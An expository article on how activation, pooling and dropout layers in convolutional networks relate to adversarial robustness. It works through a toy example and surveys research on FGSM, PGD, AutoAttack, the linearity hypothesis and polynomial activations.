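# Activation, pooling and dropout layers in convolutional networks: what removing them does to accuracy and adversarial robustness

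## What activation, pooling and dropout layers do, and how susceptibility is measured

A convolutional neural network sorts images into classes by passing them through a sequence of layers. Most of the arithmetic happens in the convolutions, which slide small grids of learned weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at every position. Designers usually put an activation function and a pooling layer between the convolutions. The activation function changes each value by a fixed nonlinear rule, and the pooling layer shrinks the output grid by summarising neighbouring values. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training.

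Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers still disagree about what the layers between the convolutions have to do with this weakness. Some think networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, others because they are too irregular, and others think training and test method matter more than either. One way to investigate is an ablation, which means removing a layer and measuring what changes. The results depend a good deal on what counts as removing a layer and on how the effect is measured.

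### One image through a small network

As an example, a 5×5 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) shows a bright vertical bar on the left and a faint patch in the lower right corner. The task is to tell whether the bar is on the left or the right.

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8&0.2&0&0\\0&1&0.2&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0.8&0&0.1&0.4\\0&0.6&0&0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

A convolution lays a small kernel $K$ of weights over each patch, multiplies, and adds up the products and a constant $b$:

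$$z_{ij}=b+\sum_{u,v}K_{uv}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

Let $b$ be 0 and let the kernel be 2×2, with 1 in its left column and −1 in its right column. The sum is then large wherever a bright column has a darker one to its right. In the second row and second column it is 1 − 0.2 + 1 − 0 = 1.8, and the whole output is

$$z=\begin{pmatrix}-1.8&1.4&0.4&0\\-2.0&1.8&0.2&0\\-1.8&1.8&-0.1&-0.3\\-1.4&1.4&-0.1&-0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

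Next, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) activation, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, leaves positive values unchanged and sets the eight negative ones to zero.

Pooling then divides the 4×4 grid into four 2×2 windows and reduces each to one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window, $p=\max_{(i,j)\in W}a_{ij}$, which gives 1.8 and 0.4 for the upper windows and 1.8 and 0 for the lower ones. Average pooling takes the mean, $p=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{(i,j)\in W}a_{ij}$, which gives 0.8, 0.15, 0.8 and 0 in the same order.

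A fully connected layer turns the four pooled numbers into one score per class, $s=Wp+c$. In this example, the constants $c$ are 0, the weights for "left" are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the weights for "right" are the same with the signs reversed. After max pooling, the scores are 1.6 for "left" and −1.6 for "right". Softmax converts scores into probabilities by $q_k=e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, which gives "left" a probability of 96.1%. With average pooling and the same weights, that probability is 81.0%. The margin, which is the "left" score minus the "right" score, is 3.2 with max pooling and 1.45 with average pooling. The answer changes to "right" when the margin drops below zero.

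A linear operation satisfies $f(u+v)=f(u)+f(v)$ and scales with its input. ReLU is nonlinear because ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, while ReLU(0) is 0. Max pooling is also nonlinear because (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a maximum of 1, but their sum, (1, 1), has a maximum of 1 rather than 2. Average pooling is linear, and so are convolutions and fully connected layers apart from their added constants. Softmax is nonlinear, but it preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class. A network without activations therefore collapses into a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) if it uses average pooling, but not necessarily if it uses max pooling.

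Dropout works differently because it acts only in training. With drop probability $p$, it multiplies the values $x$ of a layer by a random mask $m$ of zeros and ones, in the form that *Efficient Sparse Training with Structured Dropout* (2024) gives:

$$m\sim\text{Bernoulli}(1-p),\qquad \bar{x}=\frac{1}{1-p}\,x\odot m$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. If $p$ is 0.5 and the mask is (1, 1, 0, 1), the pooled values (1.8, 0.4, 1.8, 0) become (3.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The rescaling keeps the average over many masks equal to the original value. The same mask multiplies the gradient on the way back, so a dropped unit passes no correction to the weights that feed it. (Papers differ on notation: in *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019), $p$ is the probability of keeping a value.)

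At test time this version of dropout does nothing. *Dropout* (Srivastava et al., 2014) describes an older version that leaves the training values unscaled and uses smaller weights at test time. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats the two versions as equivalent. Both are linear at test time. The main exception, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions, is leaving dropout on at test time to see how much predictions vary from mask to mask.

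### Why designers adopted these layers

The best-known evidence for ReLU and for one form of pooling comes from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced the network now known as AlexNet. The usual activation before then was a saturating curve such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs and so passes back very small gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh. Krizhevsky and his colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each network and used no regularisation. The comparison measured training speed, so it doesn't show whether a tanh network would end up less accurate given enough time.

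Pooling reduces computation and makes the output depend less on exactly where in a window a feature sits. Krizhevsky and colleagues added overlap to this older technique by placing 3×3 windows two pixels apart, so that neighbouring windows share a row or column. Compared with 2×2 windows at the same spacing, this lowered the top-1 error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by 0.4 percentage points and the top-5 error by 0.3. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the five with the highest scores. The gain is small, and because both versions used pooling, it doesn't show that pooling is better than no pooling.

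In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout to reduce overfitting. They randomly omitted half of the feature detectors on each training case, so that no detector could rely on particular others being present. AlexNet used dropout in its fully connected layers.

All of this predates the discovery of adversarial examples in image networks, and nobody chose these layers with attacks in mind.

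### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Start from an image $x$ that the classifier assigns to its correct class. An adversarial example is another image $z$, with valid pixel values, that lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and that the classifier assigns to some other class. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and it means little without the norm that measures the distance. The two common ones are

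$$\|r\|_\infty=\max_i|r_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|r\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}$$

where $r=z-x$. An ℓ∞ budget limits how far any single pixel may move but lets every pixel move that far. An ℓ2 budget limits the total Euclidean length, so an attacker can spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

To find such an image, most attacks use the loss, a number $L$ that training tries to make small and that grows as the correct class loses probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker computes it with respect to the pixels and moves uphill. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step:

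$$z=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

In the small network with max pooling, the gradient is nonzero at nine pixels. Two of these are already black and cannot go lower, so the attack with $\varepsilon$ = 0.28 moves the other seven by 0.28 each, a perturbation of size 0.28 in ℓ∞ and about 0.74 in ℓ2. Based on the gradient, the margin should fall from 3.2 to 0.4. It actually falls to 0.1, and the network still classifies the image as "left". The estimate is off because the step switched on a ReLU in the lower right window, which had been at zero, where its derivative is also zero, and because the maximum in the lower left window moved to a different position.

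An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. I-FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) are the standard examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the PGD step as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget. PGD often starts from a random point near the image. On the toy image, small steps bring three more pixels into play once the ReLU has switched on and the maximum has moved, and the margin ends at −0.16. So this network withstands FGSM at a budget of 0.28 and fails against an iterative attack at the same budget. A reported robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is always accuracy against a particular attack,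 and a weak attack makes it too high.

PGD can be too weak as well. Croce and Hein attribute its failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), whose gradient can round to zero when a network is very confident. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not change when all scores grow by the same factor. The third, FAB, is a different gradient-based attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against gradient masking, where gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the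 original papers in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

In Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ tests, the best ordinary PGD variant with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% across the models, while their own PGD with the new loss left 48.53%. The networks were the same, so the six-point difference came from the attack alone. If an ablation moves robust accuracy by only two or three points under plain PGD, a stronger attack may therefore change the result. AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness. When *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) appeared, the RobustBench leaderboard used it to rank more than 120 defended models.

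All the attacks so far except Square Attack are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has at most the network's outputs. He can query the network many times, or compute a perturbation on a different model, the source, and hope that it also fools the victim. The second method, called a transfer attack, is usually weaker than a white-box attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks.

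They got that network by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images made afresh against the current state of the model. As a formula it is a minimum over the weights $\theta$ of a worst case over perturbations $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier version of adversarial training used FGSM for the inner maximum. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on images perturbed with FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25. Because the test used the same attack as the training, the result is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

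### Lipschitz constants

Attacks can show that a network fails, but proving that no perturbation up to a given size will make it fail requires a bound on how much its output can change. This bound usually comes from the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest $L$ such that $\|f(x+r)-f(x)\|\le L\|r\|$ for all $x$ and $r$. For a stack of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole stack.

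Szegedy and colleagues proved that ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs and argued that max pooling does not either, so any growth has to come from the weights or any normalisation layers. The max pooling argument holds only if the windows do not overlap. AlexNet's 3×3 windows start two pixels apart, so one value can be the maximum of four windows, and a change in it then doubles in Euclidean length. Average pooling over non-overlapping 2×2 windows at least halves the Euclidean length of any change.

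In the small network each pooled value is either zero or a sum of four pixels with weights 1 and −1. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can therefore move each pooled value by at most $4\varepsilon$ and the margin by at most $16\varepsilon$, so no attack with a budget below 3.2/16 = 0.2 can change the answer. The iterative attack succeeded at 0.28, and the constant doesn't determine whether an attack could succeed between 0.2 and 0.28. For networks in general, *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives $\varepsilon L<\delta/\sqrt{2}$ as a condition that guarantees the answer won't change, where $\delta$ is the gap between the top two scores and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant near the image. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a standard bound valid for all inputs grows exponentially with depth, while the network may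 be much flatter around any given image. A small enough constant therefore guarantees robustness for a given gap between the scores, but a large bound is not evidence that the network is vulnerable.

### Four things that papers call removal

Researchers use "removing" a layer to mean several different things. They may delete it from a trained network and leave the weights unchanged. They may retrain without it, either from scratch or by fine-tuning the trained network after deleting the layer. They may replace it, for instance max pooling with average pooling or ReLU with a smooth function. Or they may keep it when the network computes its output and ignore it only when computing gradients for an attack.

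Deleting a layer mostly tests how far the remaining weights had adapted to it. In the small network with max pooling, deleting the ReLU raises the margin only from 3.2 to 3.3, because the largest value in a window is usually positive anyway. With average pooling, the same deletion lowers the margin from 1.45 to exactly 0, because negative values now count in the averages. Neither result supports a general conclusion about ReLU. Deleting dropout changes nothing in the version that rescales during training, because that layer is already inactive at test time, so only retraining without it can show an effect.

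Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried several of these on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network with 93.34% clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) on CIFAR-10. They removed the ReLUs from its last two blocks and used the altered network to generate transfer attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, against other, unaltered networks. The table gives the attacks' success rate against one of those networks, a wide ResNet. I-FGSM ran for 100 steps.

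| ReLUs in the last two blocks of the source | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 39.52% | 64.32% |
| Deleted, weights unchanged | 28.70% | 76.70% |
| Deleted, then fine-tuned | 55.38% | 91.36% |
| Ignored only in the gradient | 55.64% | 91.60% |

Deleting the ReLUs weakened the FGSM attack and strengthened the iterative attack. Fine-tuning improved both, though Guo and colleagues picked the best epoch after seeing the results and call that row a reference only. Adversarial examples from networks trained from scratch without those ReLUs fooled the wide ResNet about as often as examples from the fully fine-tuned networks. They fooled the original VGG-19 much less often, because a fine-tuned network still resembles the one it started from. Guo and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs for these figures, and for the altered source networks they plot the loss on clean images instead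 of reporting accuracy.

The table compares sources for building attacks against victims that kept all their layers, so it doesn't show that networks without ReLUs are less robust. In the last row, even the source network is unchanged. It classifies every image as before and is just as robust, but ignoring a layer when calculating the gradient produces a better attack. *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) changes the derivative of ReLU instead of discarding it. With PGD on a ResNet-50 source, the success rate against a DenseNet was 36.86% with the ordinary gradient, 59.34% with the ReLU derivative ignored, and 62.80% with the altered derivative.

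### Why attack success rate is not enough

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose classification the attack makes wrong. Usually researchers attack only images that the model had right to begin with. If $A$ is clean accuracy, $S$ the success rate on those images and $R$ robust accuracy, then

$$R=A\,(1-S)$$

Suppose a network has 93% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 60% of the images it classifies correctly, so its robust accuracy is 37%. If removing a layer lowers clean accuracy to 60% and the attack's success rate to 45%, robust accuracy falls to 33%, even though the lower success rate makes the removal look like a defence. The extreme case is a model that gives every image the same label. No attack can succeed against it, but its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

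Szegedy and colleagues found a milder version of this in the first paper on the subject. They trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The classifiers became harder to fool, as the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14. But their test error without any attack also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%.

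Papers also differ in which images they use to calculate the success rate. Some include the whole test set and count images the model already misclassified as successes, so the success rate is $1-R$. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images that all of their victim models classify correctly, which is fair for comparing attacks on a fixed set of models. But if removing a layer makes one of the models much less accurate, the shared set shrinks to the images that even this model classifies correctly, which are likely to be the easy ones.

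## The view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets scattered densely through image space, and early explanations attributed these pockets to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs too linearly. ReLU, for example, is linear on each side of zero, which helps make networks easy to train. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, a network with stronger nonlinearities should be harder to fool.

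### How small changes add up

The argument starts with a single linear score $w^\top x$, which has one weight for each of the $n$ values in the image. An attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ in which no value exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the score changes by $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. Each term is largest when $\eta_i=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$, which makes it $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The largest possible change is therefore

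$$w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. The budget stays the same however many pixels there are, while the change in the score grows with $n$.

Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range. Suppose each input value can change by $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and a linear classifier's weights have an average magnitude of $m = 0.1$. With $n$ input values, the score can change by up to $\varepsilon mn$. That is 0.31 for a 28×28 greyscale digit, which has 784 values, and 59 for a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. The second change is 192 times as large.

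Random noise of the same size does far less, because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. If all the weights have about the same magnitude, random signs typically move the score by $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.011 for the digit and 0.15 for the colour image. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on such noise protected networks less than training on adversarial examples. They trained maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, with two kinds of random noise. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of MNIST images perturbed with FGSM, about as many as after ordinary training.

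The factor of 192 depends on holding $m$ fixed, but in practice weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that designers usually initialise weights with a variance of $1/n$, to keep the spread of values steady from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest change in the score is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.11 for the digit and 1.5 for the colour image, a factor of 14. The growth would disappear only if weights shrank as fast as $1/n$.

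Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the loss gradients of common deep ReLU networks follow the same square-root law at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary training and adversarial training with PGD, but faded as they increased the regularisation. The effect in deep networks is therefore weaker than the original formula suggests.

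Tanay and Griffin (2016) made a more basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. A change in the score matters only relative to the score itself, and $w^\top x$ also grows in proportion to $n$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between the two stays constant. To test this, they trained two linear support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, one on 28×28 images and the other on 200×200 images. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of 4.6 and 31, respectively. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

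This result is compatible with the square-root law because it concerns trained weights, while the law concerns random weights at initialisation. Enlarging a digit repeats its pattern over more pixels, and trained weights follow that pattern, so the terms of $w^\top x$ add up much as the terms of the attack do. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so most of the terms of $w^\top x$ cancel. A linear classifier's vulnerability therefore depends on how large its margin on real images is compared with $\varepsilon mn$, not on the number of pixels alone.

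### What the success of FGSM shows

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its loss is roughly linear close to a given image. FGSM therefore applies the sign perturbation above with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image in place of $w$. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if networks behave almost linearly, this attack should fool them with only one gradient computation, and it did.

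| Model | Test images | ε | Clean error | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 1.6% | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | not given | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 0.94% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | not given | 87.15% | 96.6% |

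The budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this by arguing that the digits are almost purely black and white and that people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with a budget of 0.1 on ordinary pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues don't report how much these error rates vary over repeated runs.

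Goodfellow and colleagues supported their view with two further observations. When they gradually increased $\varepsilon$ along the FGSM direction for one MNIST image, the maxout network's ten class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. This would not happen if adversarial examples lay in small pockets. They also tested other models on adversarial examples made on a maxout network. When softmax regression also got one of these wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to images near a stored template, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble one linear classifier, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer. This account also fits Guo and colleagues' finding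 that ignoring ReLUs in the gradient makes transfer attacks stronger.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls linear behaviour the primary cause of adversarial examples in its abstract, but only a sufficient cause in its introduction. Its error rates support only the claim that linearity is sufficient. Logistic regression has no hidden layer and no activation between layers, and FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation of such a model within an ℓ∞ budget. The model's error rises from 1.6% to 99% under this attack, which proves that a classifier can be vulnerable without nonlinearity being the cause. FGSM also succeeds against a maxout network, but this shows only that following the gradient leads to a nearby misclassification, which can also happen with a strongly curved function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more nonlinearity along FGSM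 directions than along random ones. An appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also cites earlier findings that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

Even the weaker claim holds only under some conditions, because a linear classifier can have 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100×100 images whose left halves are random noise and whose right halves are black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

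They also argued that linear models and deep networks fail in different ways. The perturbation that fools logistic regression on MNIST is easy to see and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The one that Goodfellow and colleagues used against GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network, has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 and looks like noise. An explanation of why linear models fail may therefore not apply to deep networks.

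Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to test the hypothesis by varying the weight decay of small, fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST. As they increased the strength of FGSM, the networks' accuracy curves kept crossing, but their confidence curves stayed well apart. They concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but that the accuracy curves did not show that it directly causes the errors. The experiment is a weak test of linearity, because reducing a linear function's weights does not make it less linear. Shrinking all the weights of a linear score by the same factor shrinks the score and the attacker's change to it equally, which lowers confidence without changing the answers. Li and colleagues also deliberately used a weak attack, because they feared that a strong one would hide the differences between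 networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) finds that interference between features is a more specific cause of vulnerability in linear networks. Its experiments used two-layer networks without activation functions, trained to identify which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. The middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were groups, so the networks had to represent the groups by overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. Changing one group's inputs therefore also affects other groups' scores.

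Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best ℓ2 perturbation from these overlaps, and PGD found nearly the same one. The cosine similarity between the two, averaged over five training runs, was 0.97 with six groups in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 groups in 30 dimensions. Transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as their overlaps became more alike. This work confirms that an entirely linear network can be vulnerable, but it traces the vulnerability to compression. It also attributes transfer to a shared arrangement of features, so the agreement between softmax regression and maxout networks doesn't by itself favour the linearity hypothesis. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

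### Ease of training and radial basis function networks

Goodfellow and colleagues saw a conflict between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool. ReLU and maxout units are linear over large regions by design. Sigmoid units saturate, as tanh units do, but practitioners try to keep them in the middle range, where the curve is nearly straight. The resulting steady gradients help training, but they also let a small perturbation pass through the network without weakening.

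Their example of the alternative was the radial basis function (RBF) network. A unit in this network computes

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\exp\big((x-\mu)^\top\beta\,(x-\mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is a template and $\beta$ makes the exponent negative away from it. The output is high near the template and falls towards zero in every direction. A linear unit, by contrast, responds ever more strongly the further an image moves along its weights.

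Under FGSM at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Confidence can be this low because the class outputs do not have to add up to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the networks on pure Gaussian noise, counting any class probability above 0.5 as an error. The RBF network made no such errors, while softmax regression made them on 59.8% of the noise images and a maxout network on 98.35%.

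On this evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, meaning that the networks have low confidence when fooled. Low confidence is useful to a system that can decline to answer, but one that has to pick a class would still be wrong on more than half the adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues give no clean error rate for the RBF network, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes the attack caused. They also attacked it only with FGSM, which is a poor test of a model whose gradients almost vanish for inputs far from its templates.

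RBF networks resisted perturbations but generalised less well and were harder to train. An RBF unit compares an image with a fixed template, so it works poorly on digits that are shifted or otherwise transformed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every version with enough quadratic inhibition to resist perturbations had a high error even on its training images. They hoped that better optimisation methods would make such networks trainable. They thought generic remedies such as dropout would not significantly reduce vulnerability.

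The theory still allows for robust networks with ordinary activations. A network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any function, including one whose output stays constant around each training image, which a linear model cannot represent. But standard training does not require the network to learn such a function.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, argue that such comparisons don't show that linearity causes vulnerability. Neural networks and support vector machines with radial basis functions differ in nonlinearity, but they also differ in training, and either might explain the difference in robustness. Nar and colleagues suspect the cross-entropy loss. They proved that a linear classifier trained with this loss can have a much smaller margin than the best linear classifier for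 the same data if the training points lie in a low-dimensional plane away from the origin. Nonlinearity can't explain this difference in margin, because both classifiers are linear.

### Higher powers of ReLU

A more direct way to test the hypothesis is to make the activation itself more nonlinear. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, studied a memory model that compares an input with stored patterns and raises each overlap to a power:

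$$F_n(x)=\begin{cases}x^n & x\ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

They showed that this model corresponds to a network with one hidden layer, whose activation is essentially the derivative of $F_n$. When the power in $F_n$ is 2, the activation is ReLU, and higher powers give rectified polynomials.

High powers keep many weak matches from outweighing a strong one. Suppose an image overlaps with one stored pattern by 1 and with ten others by 0.5. With ReLU, the ten weak matches contribute 5 in total and the strong match contributes 1. With $n$ = 30, the activation is proportional to the 29th power of the overlap, so the ten together contribute only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ times as much as the strong match. The model then classifies the image by its closest prototype, and a perturbation made of many tiny changes has little effect.

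Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained such models on MNIST with 2,000 stored patterns. Test error on clean images hardly varied, at 1.51% for $n$ = 2, 1.44% for $n$ = 3, 1.61% for $n$ = 20 and 1.80% for $n$ = 30. For each model, they then moved every test image along the gradient until it was one step past the decision boundary, and tested the altered images on the other models. The model with $n$ = 30 still correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the models with $n$ = 2 and $n$ = 3. Images did transfer between $n$ = 2 and $n$ = 3, so the small step past the boundary doesn't fully explain why they failed to transfer to $n$ = 30.

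The title is stronger than this result supports, because the 97% is accuracy against transfer attacks. When Krotov and Hopfield attacked the $n$ = 30 model directly, they fooled it almost every time, because the attack continued until the label changed. They set no limit on perturbation size and reported no sizes, so the experiment doesn't measure robust accuracy in the usual sense. Their evidence from the direct attack is a set of sample images, in which the altered digits for $n$ = 30 look like a blend of two digits and those for $n$ = 2 look like the original with speckles. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concluded that experiments did not support the claims about robustness and human-like perception.

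Krotov and Hopfield also tried replacing ReLU with higher rectified polynomials in standard networks. They mention only in their discussion that these networks were more robust than ReLU networks but less robust than the memory models, and they give no figures. They conclude that other parts of their training method also matter for robustness. They used only fully connected networks and left convolutional ones to later work. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) warns against assuming that arbitrary networks with high-degree activations share the memory model's robustness.

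### Polynomial ReLU and the solutions that training finds

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network may be able to represent a robust function and still not learn it. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) later showed theoretically that gradient training of ReLU networks with one hidden layer favours non-robust solutions even where robust ones exist. Such a preference among possible solutions is called implicit bias.

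Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether a different activation would change the preference. Their polynomial ReLU replaces the output of a hidden neuron with weights $w$ by

$$\frac{[\max(0,w^\top x)]^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

which is ordinary ReLU when $p$ = 1. For an image of length 1, the formula equals the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between image and weights. A larger $p$ therefore penalises neurons that point only roughly towards the image.

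The theory covers two classes with $K$ subclasses in total, where the subclass centres are at right angles to each other and the data has little scatter around them. ReLU neurons tend to learn the average direction of each class, while neurons with $p\ge3$ tend to learn the individual subclass centres. Both solutions classify clean data well, but they differ in their robustness to adversarial attack.

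In an example with ten subclasses, six in the positive class and four in the negative, an attacker starts with an image exactly at one of the positive centres. The attacker lowers the image's component along each positive centre by 0.1 and raises it along each negative centre by 0.1, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of only 0.32. In the ReLU solution, the score for the positive class falls from 1 to 0.4 and the score for the negative class rises from 0 to 0.4, so the image is on the boundary. As in the $\varepsilon mn$ argument, the small changes add up. With $p$ = 3 and a neuron for each centre, the scores after the same attack are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 4 × 0.1³ = 0.004, so the image is still classified correctly by a wide margin. In general, the ReLU solution fails at a perturbation length of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, which shrinks as the number of subclasses $K$ grows. The other solution withstands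 perturbations up to a length of about 0.71, half the distance to the nearest centre of the opposite class.

Min and Vidal proved these limits for the two idealised classifiers, but only conjectured that training would find those classifiers. In simulations with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, repeated ten times at each level of scatter, trained networks came close to the predicted solutions. *Feature Averaging* (2024) then proved that gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks learns averages of cluster centres. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that, with polynomial ReLU and this kind of data, an idealised form of gradient descent reaches an optimally robust classifier without adversarial training.

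They also tested the activation on ordinary MNIST digits, using fully connected networks with one hidden layer. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs, with a reported spread of at most 0.6 percentage points. The ℓ∞ attack was one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD from AutoAttack.

| | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
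| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2, ε = 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

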